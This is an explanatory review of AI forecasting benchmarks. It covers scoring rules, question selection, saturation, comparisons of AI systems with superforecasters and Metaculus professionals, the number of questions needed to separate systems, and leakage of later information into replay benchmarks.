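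Xu and colleagues list the usual scoring rules for such forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, in effect asks a yes/no question at every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores. If forecasters give only certain quantiles, testers use the pinball loss. For a 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 times the shortfall if the outcome is above the forecast, and 0.05 times the excess if it is below. Suppose a forecaster puts the 95% quantile for Apple's weekly share price change at 6%. Her loss is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 if the price rises 8%, and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 if it rises 2%. Because the penalty is lopsided, she does best to name the number she thinks the outcome has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

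Numerical questions can also change how models rank. Lee and colleagues found that some models with good Brier scores ranked lower on CRPS. Estimating the probability of one event and describing a range of outcomes are apparently somewhat different skills, so a benchmark with only yes/no questions doesn't test a skill that a forecaster might need.

Errors on numerical questions are hard to compare because the questions use different scales. An error of 100 is tiny for a share index and huge for a count of hurricanes. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) divides each system's error by the typical error of all systems on that question, and takes the logarithm. This is the numerical version of subtracting a question's average Brier score. FutureSearch's question set BTF-3 combines a ranked probability score for its numerical questions with the Brier score for the others. Epoch AI charts the combined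 score but keeps the two parts in its data, which is sensible, because a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

### Removing questions that are nearly settled

Removing the half of ForecastBench's market questions that have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1 would make the test look much harder. If the market's average Brier score is 0.077 on all questions and 0.015 on this nearly settled half, it must be 0.139 on the other half. Removing the nearly settled questions would then lower the market price's Brier Index from 72.3 to 62.7 without any change in forecasting skill.

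Whether the harder test would also be a better one depends on how much forecasters disagree on the questions that remain. Suppose the true probability is *p*, one forecaster knows it, and another is always off by *d* in the same direction. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after

16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

independent questions. For an error of 10 percentage points, that is 400 questions at *p* = 0.5 and only 76 at *p* = 0.05. So an error of a given size is actually easier to detect on a nearly settled question, because the outcomes are less noisy.

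But errors on nearly settled questions are usually smaller. If one forecaster gives the correct 5% and a weaker one gives 8%, telling them apart takes about 840 questions. Removing these questions therefore makes sense if all the systems give almost the same probabilities on them, but if some regularly give 15% when they should give 5%, the benchmark would lose some of its best evidence.

### Harder or just noisier

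*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests its system on ForecastBench and another set that it calls more challenging. Worse scores on a new set could mean that the questions need more skill, or only that the outcomes are closer to random. Everyone would score badly on a benchmark of coin flips, with a Brier score of at least 0.25 on average, but the benchmark would be useless for comparing good forecasters.

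Bo, Budescu and colleagues, in *An IRT forecasting model*, keep the two apart. They adapt item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests, and estimate both a question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones. In a simplified form,

Brier score = difficulty + discrimination × forecaster effect + noise.

The two-way model is the special case in which every question has a discrimination of 1. A coin flip has high difficulty and a discrimination near zero. On geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the estimates of people's skill correlated highly with their ordinary Brier scores, so the added complexity changed little. The more complicated model may help more with questions chosen to be hard. Prophet Arena uses a model of this kind to give less weight to questions that the market has nearly settled,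 according to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*.

A tester can look for useful questions before the outcomes are known. *Evolving with Open Worlds* calls a question hard if the systems' average forecast is close to 50%, and separately measures how much the systems disagree. If every system says 50%, the outcome cannot separate them, but if half say 10% and half say 90%, the average is the same and one group will score much better than the other. Disagreement can come from careless errors as well as from real differences in judgment, but both are worth detecting.

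Waiting for the outcomes and keeping only the questions that current models got wrong biases the test. If 1,000 events each have a 20% chance of happening, a model that correctly says 20% every time will look wrong on the 200 or so that happen. On those 200 alone, its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.64, while a model that says 60% every time scores 0.16. On all 1,000 questions, the first model would have scored 0.16 and the second 0.32.

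This filter also creates false progress. The model used to choose the questions made its worst errors on them, partly through bad luck. A new model that is no better overall will be unlucky on somewhat different questions, so it will usually score better on the selected ones. Wrongly resolved questions add to the problem, because a good model tends to get them "wrong" and the filter keeps them.

A tester can use past failures to choose what to ask next. If models do badly on the timing of court rulings, she can write new questions about court rulings and keep all of them, however they resolve. Some of the old failures will have been bad luck, and the models' scores on those topics will recover. A weakness that persists on the new questions is probably real, and the tester has measured it without selecting for surprising outcomes.

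## When a forecasting benchmark is saturated

A forecasting benchmark is saturated when it can no longer rank the best systems or show further progress. People often conclude that this has happened when AI systems match the best human forecasters, but those systems can still have plenty of room to improve. They reach a real limit only when they get the best score possible with the available information. A benchmark can become saturated before or after systems reach either level.

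For example, the general public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to Bastani and colleagues, and the leaderboard still showed progress among the models that had passed it. Conversely, if ten teams build on the same language model and the same news search, their scores may be too close to rank, even though a good human forecaster would easily beat them all. On a benchmark of coin flips, everyone who answers 50% has the best possible expected score, so they all match the best human and tie with each other.

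### The best possible score

Let *q* be the probability of an event given all the information anyone could obtain on the day of the forecast. Even a forecaster who reports *q* has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.21 if *q* is 0.7. A benchmark's floor, the lowest expected score a forecaster can achieve on it, is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over its questions. If *q* is 0.7 for half of them and 0.95 for the rest, the floor is about 0.129. A lucky forecaster can score below the floor on a few questions, but not over thousands.

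The floor depends on what information counts as obtainable. Suppose public reporting gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, and a survey of the legislators would move this to 90% with probability 0.6 or to 40% with probability 0.4. The 70% forecast was good given the public reporting, but somebody with the survey would expect a score of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15 instead of 0.21. AI systems may lower the practical floor because they can read far more than people do. De Neufville mentions that an agent from Preseen, the company he works with, read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board to answer one Metaculus question.

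Nobody can observe *q* for a real event, which either happens or doesn't. But if superforecasters average 0.081 over enough questions, the floor cannot be above 0.081. No score sets a lower limit on the floor, so when scores stop improving, the systems may have reached it, or they may all share a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

Any estimate of how far AI still has to go therefore depends on a guess about the lowest Brier score a forecaster could achieve. Bastani and colleagues calculate that by October 2025 superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. They measure improvement from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, down to 0, which would take perfect foresight. If the lowest achievable score were 0.05, the same forecasts would have achieved about 85% and 75% of the possible improvement. If it were 0.07,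 they would have achieved 94% and 83%.

### How AI caught up on ForecastBench

In 2024, superforecasters clearly led the best model, scoring 0.096 against its 0.122 (lower is better). They still led in October 2025, with 0.081 against GPT-4.5's 0.101, though scores were by then adjusted for question difficulty. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores, which were improving by about 0.016 a year, and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. For dataset questions alone, they projected parity in June 2026.

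AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In July the Institute announced that AI had probably matched them overall, and that Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

The projection was only a few months late, partly by luck. It was based on models the Institute ran itself, with basic prompts and no access to news. The tournament board opened to outside teams in the same month, and by July Cassi's multi-step system led the AI entries. So some of the progress since October came from better engineering around the models and from letting outside systems enter.

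The Institute's evidence for parity is a significance test. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy. But a test with too few questions gives a high p-value for almost any two forecasters, so the result does not prove that they are equal. The superforecasters' median was in the top row of the Institute's table. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

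The case for AI is stronger on dataset questions. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, up from only one until very recently.

The human reference is also demanding. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post objected that they compare a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A system that equals the median is therefore probably more accurate than most individual superforecasters. The objection matters less for Cassi, which also combines several forecasts.

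### Human forecasts from July 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting, rejects the claim of parity. It objects that the Institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024, which superforecasters made largely alone and with little updating. In their normal work, superforecasters discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment also cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals.

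The point about teamwork is a good one, because the Institute's result is about the median of people working mostly separately, and a team might well do better. The lack of updating matters less for this comparison, because the AI systems also submit one forecast per question in each round, but it would matter to a client who wants a forecast kept current for months.

The Institute concedes that the age of the forecasts makes its comparison less reliable. Superforecasters can also use much better AI assistants in 2026 than they could in 2024. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. Superforecasters might gain less than ordinary forecasters from such help.

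As of early December, the Institute did not appear to have published results from its planned autumn round with superforecasters. Good Judgment had already objected that another one-off round would only provide a newer comparison that would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing competition with updates, on questions nominated by people who have decisions to make.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers recent evidence on superforecasters, but it compares them with a prediction market rather than with AI. Across 16 races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Those figures assumed that Mary Peltola would win the undecided race in Alaska. If she lost, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. Iowa, where superforecasters gave the winner 52% and Polymarket 43%, accounts for 0.006 of the 0.015 lead,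 and Ohio and Michigan add 0.005. In all three states, the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in a Democrat who won. Senate races on the same night tend to swing together, so these results are much less evidence than 16 independent questions would be.

The Institute also says that parity with superforecasters would not mean ForecastBench is saturated, because AI systems may go on to exceed them. Good Judgment's objections don't weaken this argument. If the human reference is too weak, AI has further to go before it matches the best human teams, and the benchmark has more left to measure.

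### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus collects new human forecasts in each season in which it compares bots with professionals, so the comparison doesn't rely on old ones. The table gives the bot team's head-to-head scores, which are negative when the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

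| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first five intervals come from *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer.

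A constant true score of −15 would fit the intervals for all of the first four seasons, so the bots' apparent decline over that period may be due to chance. Their improvement by spring 2026 is unlikely to be due to chance, because that season's interval does not overlap with the one before. In July, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That was true of the four seasons to mid-2025, but the two since have been very close.

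The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the two teams are equal, because its interval is wider. To support that claim, a tester should first decide how large a difference would matter and then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 5 points either way, the spring result just passes and the summer result fails.

The comparison is fairly careful. Metaculus picks the bot team using questions that the professionals don't answer, so it doesn't select bots for good luck on the shared questions. In spring the professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly provides the teamwork that Good Judgment wants. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so they sometimes had slightly more recent news.

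In spring the bots lost on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but won on numerical ones (3.47). Some of their success on numerical questions may come from how forecasts are entered rather than from forecasting skill. If the answer has to be a whole number, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person drawing a smooth curve on the website wastes some on the values in between. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices them. There were few questions of each type, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

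Individual bots still trail the professionals, though by less than before. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, far worse than the team of the top ten bots.

### The Metaculus Cups

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus' own bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. That is in the top 3%, but most entrants answer few questions. Among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

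Specialised bots do better. Preseen came third in the same Cup. On 20 August the bot laertes led the summer Cup with about 661 points, ahead of the best human with about 621. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. Entrants choose which questions to answer, and with hundreds of them near the top places, luck strongly affects who leads on any given day. Metaculus (2026) is running another Cup until 1 January 2027.

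The Cups are good evidence that the best bots can compete with strong human forecasters, but they aren't enough to show how the two compare on average. The matched questions in the professional tournament are much better for that comparison.

### Can these benchmarks still rank the best systems?

Metaculus' tournament has trouble separating its best bots. In spring 2026 the top ten had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. *FutureEval Spring Results* concludes that none of the ten clearly stands out from the rest. Overlapping intervals are a crude test, though. If the errors of the highest and lowest scorers among the ten were independent, the 5.7-point difference between them would be just significant on its own. But it is also the largest of the 45 differences between pairs of bots, so some difference this large could well arise by luck.

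The ten bots may have similar scores because they are built alike. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. A tie between bots that share a model is weak evidence that forecasting itself has reached a limit.

Improvements to bots also still raise their scores in the tournament. Metaculus entered eight models twice, once normally and once with more reasoning before each answer, and all eight scored better with more reasoning. If extra reasoning made no difference and the eight results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the results are not independent because the questions were the same. Bots that do elaborate research have also pulled ahead of those that use a single prompt. The best single-prompt bot ranked second in mid-2025 but only 18th in spring 2026.

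Comparisons between models from different companies are less clear. OpenAI's o3, the clear winner among Metaculus' own bots in mid-2025, averaged 8.46 points in spring 2026, against 8.62 for the newer GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. GPT-5.2 may be no better at forecasting, or Metaculus' fixed prompt may suit it less. With 297 questions, the result could also be noise.

### How many questions it takes

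Suppose two systems answer the same independent questions. Their true average Brier scores differ by *δ*, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of *σ*. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, a tester needs about

*n* = 7.84*σ*²/*δ*²

questions. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 beyond that for four out of five results to get there. Half as many questions would give only about an even chance.

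| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed if *σ* = 0.10 | Questions needed if *σ* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 196 | 441 |
| 0.010 | 784 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 3,136 | 7,056 |
| 0.002 | 19,600 | 44,100 |

FutureSearch's results suggest that these values of *σ* are realistic. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 0.006 on the benchmark's 1,499 questions and came second in 99.1% of random redraws, which implies a *σ* of about 0.10. The two models are closely related and read the same research, so the gap between unrelated systems' scores probably varies more from question to question.

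A difference of 0.005 is large enough to matter, since a forecaster loses that much by being 7 percentage points off on every question. To detect it with a *σ* of 0.15, ForecastBench would need all the questions from 14 rounds, or about seven months, even if every question resolved immediately. If the questions came in blocks of five that always resolve the same way, it would need nearly three years, and by then developers would have replaced both systems. ForecastBench can distinguish systems that differ by 0.02 but, in practice, not systems that differ by 0.005.

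Metaculus' comparison of AI forecasters with professionals has about 100 questions a season. Judging by the spread of scores in spring, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or more than five years at three seasons a year. Confirming a gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000. A gap that small hardly matters, so it is more useful to rule out large differences, which takes far fewer questions.

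The same arithmetic weakens some earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters. Metaculus describes a backtest on 177 of its questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952. With a *σ* of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.011, six times the difference between the two scores. Halawi later checked informally and found that the result did not hold on other questions.

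### Are generated questions "impossible to saturate"?

FutureSearch makes this claim because its program can always write more questions. It also says that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, which is about right. By the formula above, 1,000 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.013 if *σ* is 0.15. Automatic generation therefore helps a great deal with statistical power.

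But new questions do not remove the floor. If the same program writes another 1,000 questions about the same kinds of events, the average of *q*(1 − *q*) stays about the same, and a system that already reports *q* cannot improve.

Well before that point, the systems become harder to separate. A system's expected Brier score is the floor plus the average squared distance between its forecasts and *q*. If one system is typically off by 10 percentage points and another by 8, their scores differ by 0.0036. If both halve their errors, to 5 and 4 points, the difference falls to 0.0009. The noise shrinks more slowly, so halving the errors roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to separate the systems. With a floor of 0.10 and unrelated errors, that number rises from about 4,000 to about 16,000. If the systems make mostly the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.8, many of the errors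 cancel and it rises from about 900 to about 3,500.

Wrong resolutions raise the floor, so forecasters reach it sooner. If the true floor is 0.10 and the resolver gets a random 5% of answers wrong, the best measurable score is 0.13. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on FutureSearch's first set. Nobody knows whether that set's floor is close to 0.10, but if it is, the set left almost no room for improvement from the start, even though 0.134 looks like a mediocre score.

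Generating questions faster doesn't make them independent. If the score differences had a *σ* of 0.15 and the correlation between any two questions was just 0.01, the standard error would never fall below 0.015, however many questions the program wrote. To reduce it further, the tester would have to spread the questions over more periods, which takes time that automation can't shorten.

FutureSearch can respond to saturation by changing the kind of question it generates. This is better than adding more of the same kind, although it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI already equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and wants to know how well it performs on other kinds. The significance tests don't justify that much confidence that AI has caught up, but testing it on other kinds of question makes sense even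 if people are still slightly ahead.

One kind he suggests is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A forecaster has to give the chance of a crash if the Democrats win and the chance if they lose, but only the forecast for the actual result can be scored. The effect of a victory is the difference between the two chances, and there is no recorded answer to compare that difference with.

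## Immediate scoring by replaying past events

Unlike a live benchmark, a replay benchmark can score a forecast immediately because the outcome is already known. The tester sets the pretend date after the model's knowledge cutoff. Liptay and colleagues report that each forecast takes an agent five or six minutes and costs $0.15 to $0.50. A full run over their 1,417 questions therefore costs roughly $200 to $700 and can finish in a day if enough copies run in parallel.

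The hard part is hiding everything that people published later.

### One question and its date filter

One question in WorldReasoner, the replay benchmark by Chi and colleagues, is whether ChatGPT would reach 1 billion users, and the recorded answer is No. The date filter's pretend date is normally halfway between a question's opening and its resolution. If this question had opened on 1 June and resolved on 1 December, the pretend date would be about 1 September.

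The agent receives the question and the pretend date. When it searches for ChatGPT's user numbers, the query goes to a stored collection of articles instead of the live web, and a program keeps only results dated before 1 September. The agent submits a probability and its sources, and the program scores the forecast against the recorded answer. Someone who tests another model a year later can give it the same articles.

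Chi and colleagues tested six models from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI on 120 of the benchmark's 345 questions. These averages leave out any question that opened before the model's cutoff:

| What the model could use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search | 58.7% |
| Dated search, halfway through the question | 68.8% |
| Dated search, one day before resolution | 74.7% |
| The live web, after resolution | 88.8% |

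Dated search added ten points, so the stored articles evidently contain useful information. The gain from the later date is probably larger than the six points in the table, because agents in that condition also had to draw a graph of causes and effects, a task that lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4% at the halfway date. Among agents that drew the graph, accuracy was about ten points higher at the later date.

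Agents with live web access could look up most of the answers. Some of their lead may also come from better sources, since the collection has 14,141 articles, or only about 41 per question.

### Why GPT-5.4's score fell by 16.5 points

Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the 120 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% when Chi and colleagues excluded questions that had opened before the model's August 2025 cutoff. They attribute the higher score to memorised facts.

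Memory may well explain some of the drop in accuracy, but the two percentages come from different sets of questions. They correspond to 83 correct answers out of 120 before the exclusion and 29 out of 55 after it, so GPT-5.4 got 54 of the 65 excluded questions right, or 83%. Those questions may have been easier. The rule excludes any question that opened before the cutoff, even if it resolved months after the cutoff, too late for GPT-5.4 to have memorised the outcome. So it removes many long-running questions, such as whether something dramatic will happen by a distant deadline, and a model can often get these right by answering No.

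GPT-4o could help separate the two explanations, because its cutoff of October 2023 came before nearly all of the questions opened. If it also did much better on the 65 excluded questions than on the other 55, the question mix would explain much of GPT-5.4's drop.

### Larger archives and a moving calendar

FutureSearch's first replay benchmark, Bench to the Future (2025), had 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of saved web pages. Liptay and colleagues, who built its successor, describe these questions as easy and correlated. Their Bench to the Future 2 uses the cleaned set of automatically written questions from late 2025, with about 10,100 saved pages per question on average. FutureSearch saved the pages at the time, so they contain no later edits that reveal the outcome.

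Saved pages also let researchers check whether a bad forecast was a fluke. One question was whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between mid-October and the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability at 72%, relying heavily on a union leader's threat that there would be "no going back", but no such strike followed. When Liptay and colleagues ran the agent again, it gave 75%. Both times, it apparently mistook a bargaining position for a commitment.

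Most replays ask each question once. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead replays the news day by day. An agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions and about 7.1 million articles. It can search, revise any forecast, or move on to the next day, when new articles arrive and some questions resolve. The last questions resolve on 28 March 2026. Agents can run commands on the computer that holds the articles, so Goel and colleagues had to block access to folders for later dates.

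The best agent, GPT-5.5, ended with the correct answer as its first choice on about 25% of the questions. That figure isn't comparable with WorldReasoner's 69%, because FutureSim's questions ask for a name or other short answer and offer no options. Agents may spread their probability over up to five answers. Their score on a question is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, so an agent that gives no forecast scores 0. An agent that gives 60% to a wrong name and 20% to the right one also scores 1 − (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0. Several agents had negative average scores, so they would have done better by not answering.

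FutureSim also tests how well an agent manages its work. When Goel and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 each question separately, one day before the question resolved, its accuracy was 31.2%. In the day-by-day replay, it could have read the same articles, but it had to keep its forecasts on hundreds of questions up to date. With no new articles during the three months, its accuracy was 17.9%.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also moves through a series of dates, but fixes them instead of letting the agent choose. It replays 1,568 Polymarket events, and every model forecasts on the same days with access to the same 18.8 million articles. With search, the average error fell as events unfolded. Without search, it stayed about as high throughout. A working replay should produce this difference, because only the models with search could learn anything new.

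### Why a date limit on search isn't enough

Saving millions of pages is a lot of work, so many researchers have instead used an ordinary search engine with a date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this keeps out later information, using 393 resolved Metaculus questions. The researchers searched Google for pages from before each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong hint, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

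Later information got through in several ways:

- **Later edits.** For a question from 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile launches. The page dated from 2017, but its owners had kept updating it through 2023.
- **Boxes around the article.** An old article on the same subject had a list of related stories beside it, and one of these reported a launch in December 2023.
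- **Wrong dates.** A page about NATO gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A program that double-checks the date printed on the page would have let it through.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 and mentioned no war, which strongly suggests the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

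Even a search that returns only old, unedited pages can leak information about later events, because today's search engine ranks the results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" and limited the results to before 2022, articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked high. There was little reason to connect that date with the conflict before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit mostly returned pages about the date. Checking each page for later facts cannot fix this, since the pages contain none.

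Bench to the Future has this problem too, although its pages are frozen. Its search tool sends the query to Google and drops every page that isn't in the saved collection, so the order of the results still reflects what has become important since the pages were saved.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaked information affects scores by giving a language model documents on 93 questions from 2025. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with documents free of later information. It improved to 0.108 with documents that contained strong hints or the answer.

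This experiment is close to the worst case. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model in the second condition saw only leaky pages. A real agent would find them mixed with dozens of harmless ones and might not open them. The same model judged which pages leaked and made the forecasts, so any misreadings could have affected both steps. The experiment shows how much leaked pages can raise a score, but not how much they do so in a typical backtest.

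### Filtering the live web

One compromise lets the agent search the live web but has another language model check the results for information from after the forecast date before the agent reads them. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* describes such a filter. On 61 old questions from the live benchmark FutureX, it lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. The paper gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of historical share prices, which has an old address and date but always includes the latest prices.

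Part of that drop probably comes from removing legitimate evidence. The filtering model is given the question and the correct answer, and it removes anything that strongly implies the answer. In one case it withheld a forecast of award nominations because the forecast was right, even though it had appeared two days before the announcement and a forecaster at the time could have read it. A filter that removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones biases the evidence towards the wrong answer.

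In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) avoid this by telling the filtering model only the cutoff date, not the question or answer. They gave four models the same 300 old FutureX questions under three conditions. Scores are out of 100, and harder question types count for more.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
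| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

All four scored 13 to 16 points higher with the date limit alone. That is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the paper's main test, so a developer could gain more by using a leaky search tool than by switching to the best model.

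The leak also made the models harder to tell apart. The best and worst of the four were 4.7 points apart with the content filter, but only 1.4 points apart with the date limit alone. Qwen went from second place to last, though the margins of error are too wide to draw much from the ranking. A leaky replay can therefore look saturated even when the models still differ in forecasting ability.

Ma and colleagues warn that the 13 to 16 points are not all leakage, because their filter kept only about two-fifths of the search results and sometimes removed schedules of future events and legitimate speculation. The true effect of leakage is probably smaller, by an unknown amount.

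They also checked what the filter had missed. A newer model flagged 137 of 10,000 results that passed the filter (1.37%) as containing later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. The rate is low, but an agent reads several results per question. If it reads eight, and leaks are independent, it has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one leak.

Some leaks come from the recorded resolution date. OracleProto allows articles up to the day before a question resolves. For one question about Monaco, a race report had already appeared on that last permitted day, so the filter did not exclude it.

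### What a stored archive leaves out

Testing a system on a stored archive can understate how well it would forecast in real use, because a live forecaster can search anywhere. Goel and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's forecasts about the Nepalese prime minister with Polymarket's. The model's forecasts moved in the same direction as the market's but slightly later, a delay they attribute partly to the archive's lack of social media posts. On the Super Bowl, the model was ahead of the market.

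FABench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gives a more direct measure. Eight models forecast the same 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with no search, with an archive of 20 million news pages, with filtered web search, or with both. On average, the archive alone gave about four-fifths of the gain from using both. The web added little for finance and economics, but for technology, health and culture it raised the average gain from about 1.7–3.5 points on the Brier Index with the archive alone to about 4.0–6.3 with both. Questions in these subjects are often about whether an announced product, drug approval or film will arrive on time, and the best evidence is on company and regulator websites, which a news archive may not include.

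The extra gain could also come from leaks, since only the web results can contain later information. FABench's filtering model isn't given the question either, and it rejects pages of uncertain date. A second, more careful review of 3,087 pages found only 14 that had passed the filter but disclosed later facts, so leakage probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

Benchmark builders can hide the gaps in an archive by choosing questions to fit it. Ye and colleagues kept only events for which their archive contained enough evidence for an informed forecast. This avoids impossible questions, but a system that does well on the remaining ones may do worse on events that newspapers barely cover.

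### How quickly a replay expires

A frozen question set is valid only for models whose training data ends before the events in it. The questions in Bench to the Future 2 had resolved by the end of 2025, and Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 because it had a January 2026 cutoff and showed signs of knowing the outcomes. FutureSim came out in May 2026 with questions that had resolved by late March. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a stated cutoff of April, so after about four months FutureSim's original questions were no longer safe for testing the newest models.

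FABench is designed to be refreshed. Its news archive doesn't depend on the questions, so the same program can build a new question set for any past date the archive covers. FutureSearch, by contrast, has to save pages for each question while the question is still open. As with any refreshed benchmark, scores on FABench's old and new sets aren't directly comparable.

Even a new question set may have a pretend date too close to a model's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months, but FABench's pretend date is 1 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5's stated cutoff is in June. Opus had the best score of the eight models without search, at 55.0 on the Brier Index. Its lead could come from fresher knowledge, better judgment or a small leak. The score is only 5 points above what always answering 50% would get, so Opus clearly hadn't memorised most of the outcomes.

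Replay also makes it easy to overfit, because developers can test on the same questions repeatedly. Liptay and colleagues say replay helped them build a forecasting system that scores 0.119, against 0.130 for the best single agent on the same questions. If they chose its design by testing on those questions, part of the lead may disappear on new ones. Ye and colleagues guard against this by splitting their events by date. Systems can train on events that ended before March 2026, while the test uses 230 events that began and ended between March and May. Goel and colleagues similarly developed their agent software on questions from mid-2025. Both precautions help, but outside developers can still tune to a published test set until it expires.

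### Do replay and live tests agree?

A replay is useful for choosing between systems if the system that scores best on it also tends to score best on live questions. The Agentic Time Machine paper reports the only direct test of this among these benchmarks. It compares replay scores with scores from one live FutureX round in May 2026, finds a correlation of 0.92, and concludes that replay is a reliable substitute for live testing.

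This evidence is encouraging but thin. The 11 data points come from only five methods, because three of the methods were replayed three times each and every run was compared with that method's single live result. With only five points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.99. Four of the five methods use GPT-5.4 and differ only in how they organise its work, so the result may mostly reflect the difference between GPT-5.4 and the fifth method's model, Kimi K2.5. The correlation also doesn't validate the replay scores themselves, because it could be high even if leakage raised every score by the same amount.

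Comparisons with prediction markets are a weaker check, and replays have given conflicting results. In FABench, six of the eight models finished between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market price on the Brier Index, but the comparison covered only 54 questions. In Forecast-Dojo, all 12 models did worse than the market. The best model had an error of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market, with squared errors summed over all possible answers.

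Forecast-Dojo's result is the more convincing of the two, partly because the market beat every model even though the selection of events was unfair to it. Ye and colleagues removed events for which the market already gave the actual outcome a probability close to 100%. If they kept events for which it gave the wrong outcome a probability that high, they made the market look less accurate than it was. The result also fits the live results from ForecastBench, where few systems have beaten the market price.

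A better test of replay would use systems that have already forecast a live round. After the questions resolve, the tester would give them to the same systems again, with the date set back to the day of the original forecasts, and compare the two scores on each question. If a system did much better in the replay, information from after that date would probably be leaking in. If it did much worse, the archive would probably be missing something the system had found live.

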